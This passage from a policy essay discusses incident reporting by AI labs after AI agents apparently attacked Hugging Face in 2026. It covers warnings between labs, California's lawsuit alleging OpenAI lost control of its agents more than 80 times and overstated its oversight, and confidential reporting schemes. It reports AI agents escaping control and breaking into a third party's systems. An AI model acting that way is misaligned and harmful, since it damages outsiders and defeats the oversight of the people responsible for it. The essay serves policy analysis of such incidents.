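An urgent warning to another lab about an incident does not fit neatly into any of the Forum's three activities. It is too sudden for routine sharing, it does not go to an authority, and the lab receiving it is neither part of the response team nor, as far as anyone knows, affected. Such a warning was needed in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the scheme, but Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted its search. If a private warning came earlier, neither company appears to have mentioned it.

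The scheme also leaves out some of those who most needed to know. Hugging Face, which was the victim, and Irregular, which ran the faulty tests for three developers, are not on the Forum's list of members. The Forum plans to admit more AI companies and explore sharing with governments. Adding testing contractors would probably help more than adding another large lab, because a contractor's mistake can affect several developers at once.

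### Does the California lawsuit punish candour?

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about and by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

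No court has ruled on these allegations. It is also unclear how many of the 80 cases resembled the Hugging Face intrusion and how many were closer to spam on a wiki.

OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it. Anthropic's and Meta's incidents support the point about other labs. But that argument concerns whether the state chose a fair target, and does not address what OpenAI handed over in response to the subpoenas.

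Other companies could reasonably conclude from this that openness increases their legal risk. OpenAI itself disclosed the figure of 80, and the public first learned of the June alert from its August report. About a month after that report, a public interest law group sued the company. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the group's argument that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's claim that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". A lawyer at another lab who reads both complaints may well advise publishing a shorter report.

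On the other hand, much of California's case concerns what OpenAI allegedly exaggerated or withheld. California would have had a weaker case against a company that had promised less about its tests and answered the subpoenas fully. OpenAI also could not have kept the June alert hidden for long by staying silent, since by early August 15 attorneys general had asked it to preserve its records. The suit therefore seems to penalise incomplete disclosure more than disclosure itself, though that may not reassure a company deciding what to publish.

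### Protecting those who report

Aviation offers a model for reducing that fear. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system to which US pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes the names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

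CIRCIA gives critical infrastructure companies similar protection. It bars federal and state authorities from bringing an enforcement action based on information they obtained solely from a company's report to CISA, though they can still act on what they learn by other means. California's SB 53 has no comparable limit on how the state may use incident reports.

A similar rule for frontier developers could stop anyone from using a mistaken sentence in a prompt first notice as an admission. It shouldn't protect the conduct the notice describes, or a company that leaves out what it knows. Victims would keep their right to compensation.

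The main objection to confidential reporting is that it also hides patterns from the public. People outside OpenAI and the state government learned about the 80 cases only because California sued. An agency that receives confidential reports would need to publish regular totals, with enough detail to distinguish a break-in from a nuisance. California's planned anonymous totals could do this if the state defined an incident more widely.

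Protection for companies does not help their employees. Reuters learned from people familiar with the matter that OpenAI had known about the wiki, and OpenAI's *Raising concerns policy* lists leaks to the media as misconduct. Most companies have such a rule, and it is legitimate, since a leak can tip off a thief or reveal an unfixed flaw. SB 53 protects certain employees who take serious concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone senior in the company, but not those who go to the press. An employee who thinks the company should have warned a small website's owner would struggle to get that protection even through those channels, because it generally depends on a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. A company could address this itself by letting any employee ask the person leading the response, in writing, why a known victim has not yet been told, and requiring an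 answer within a day.
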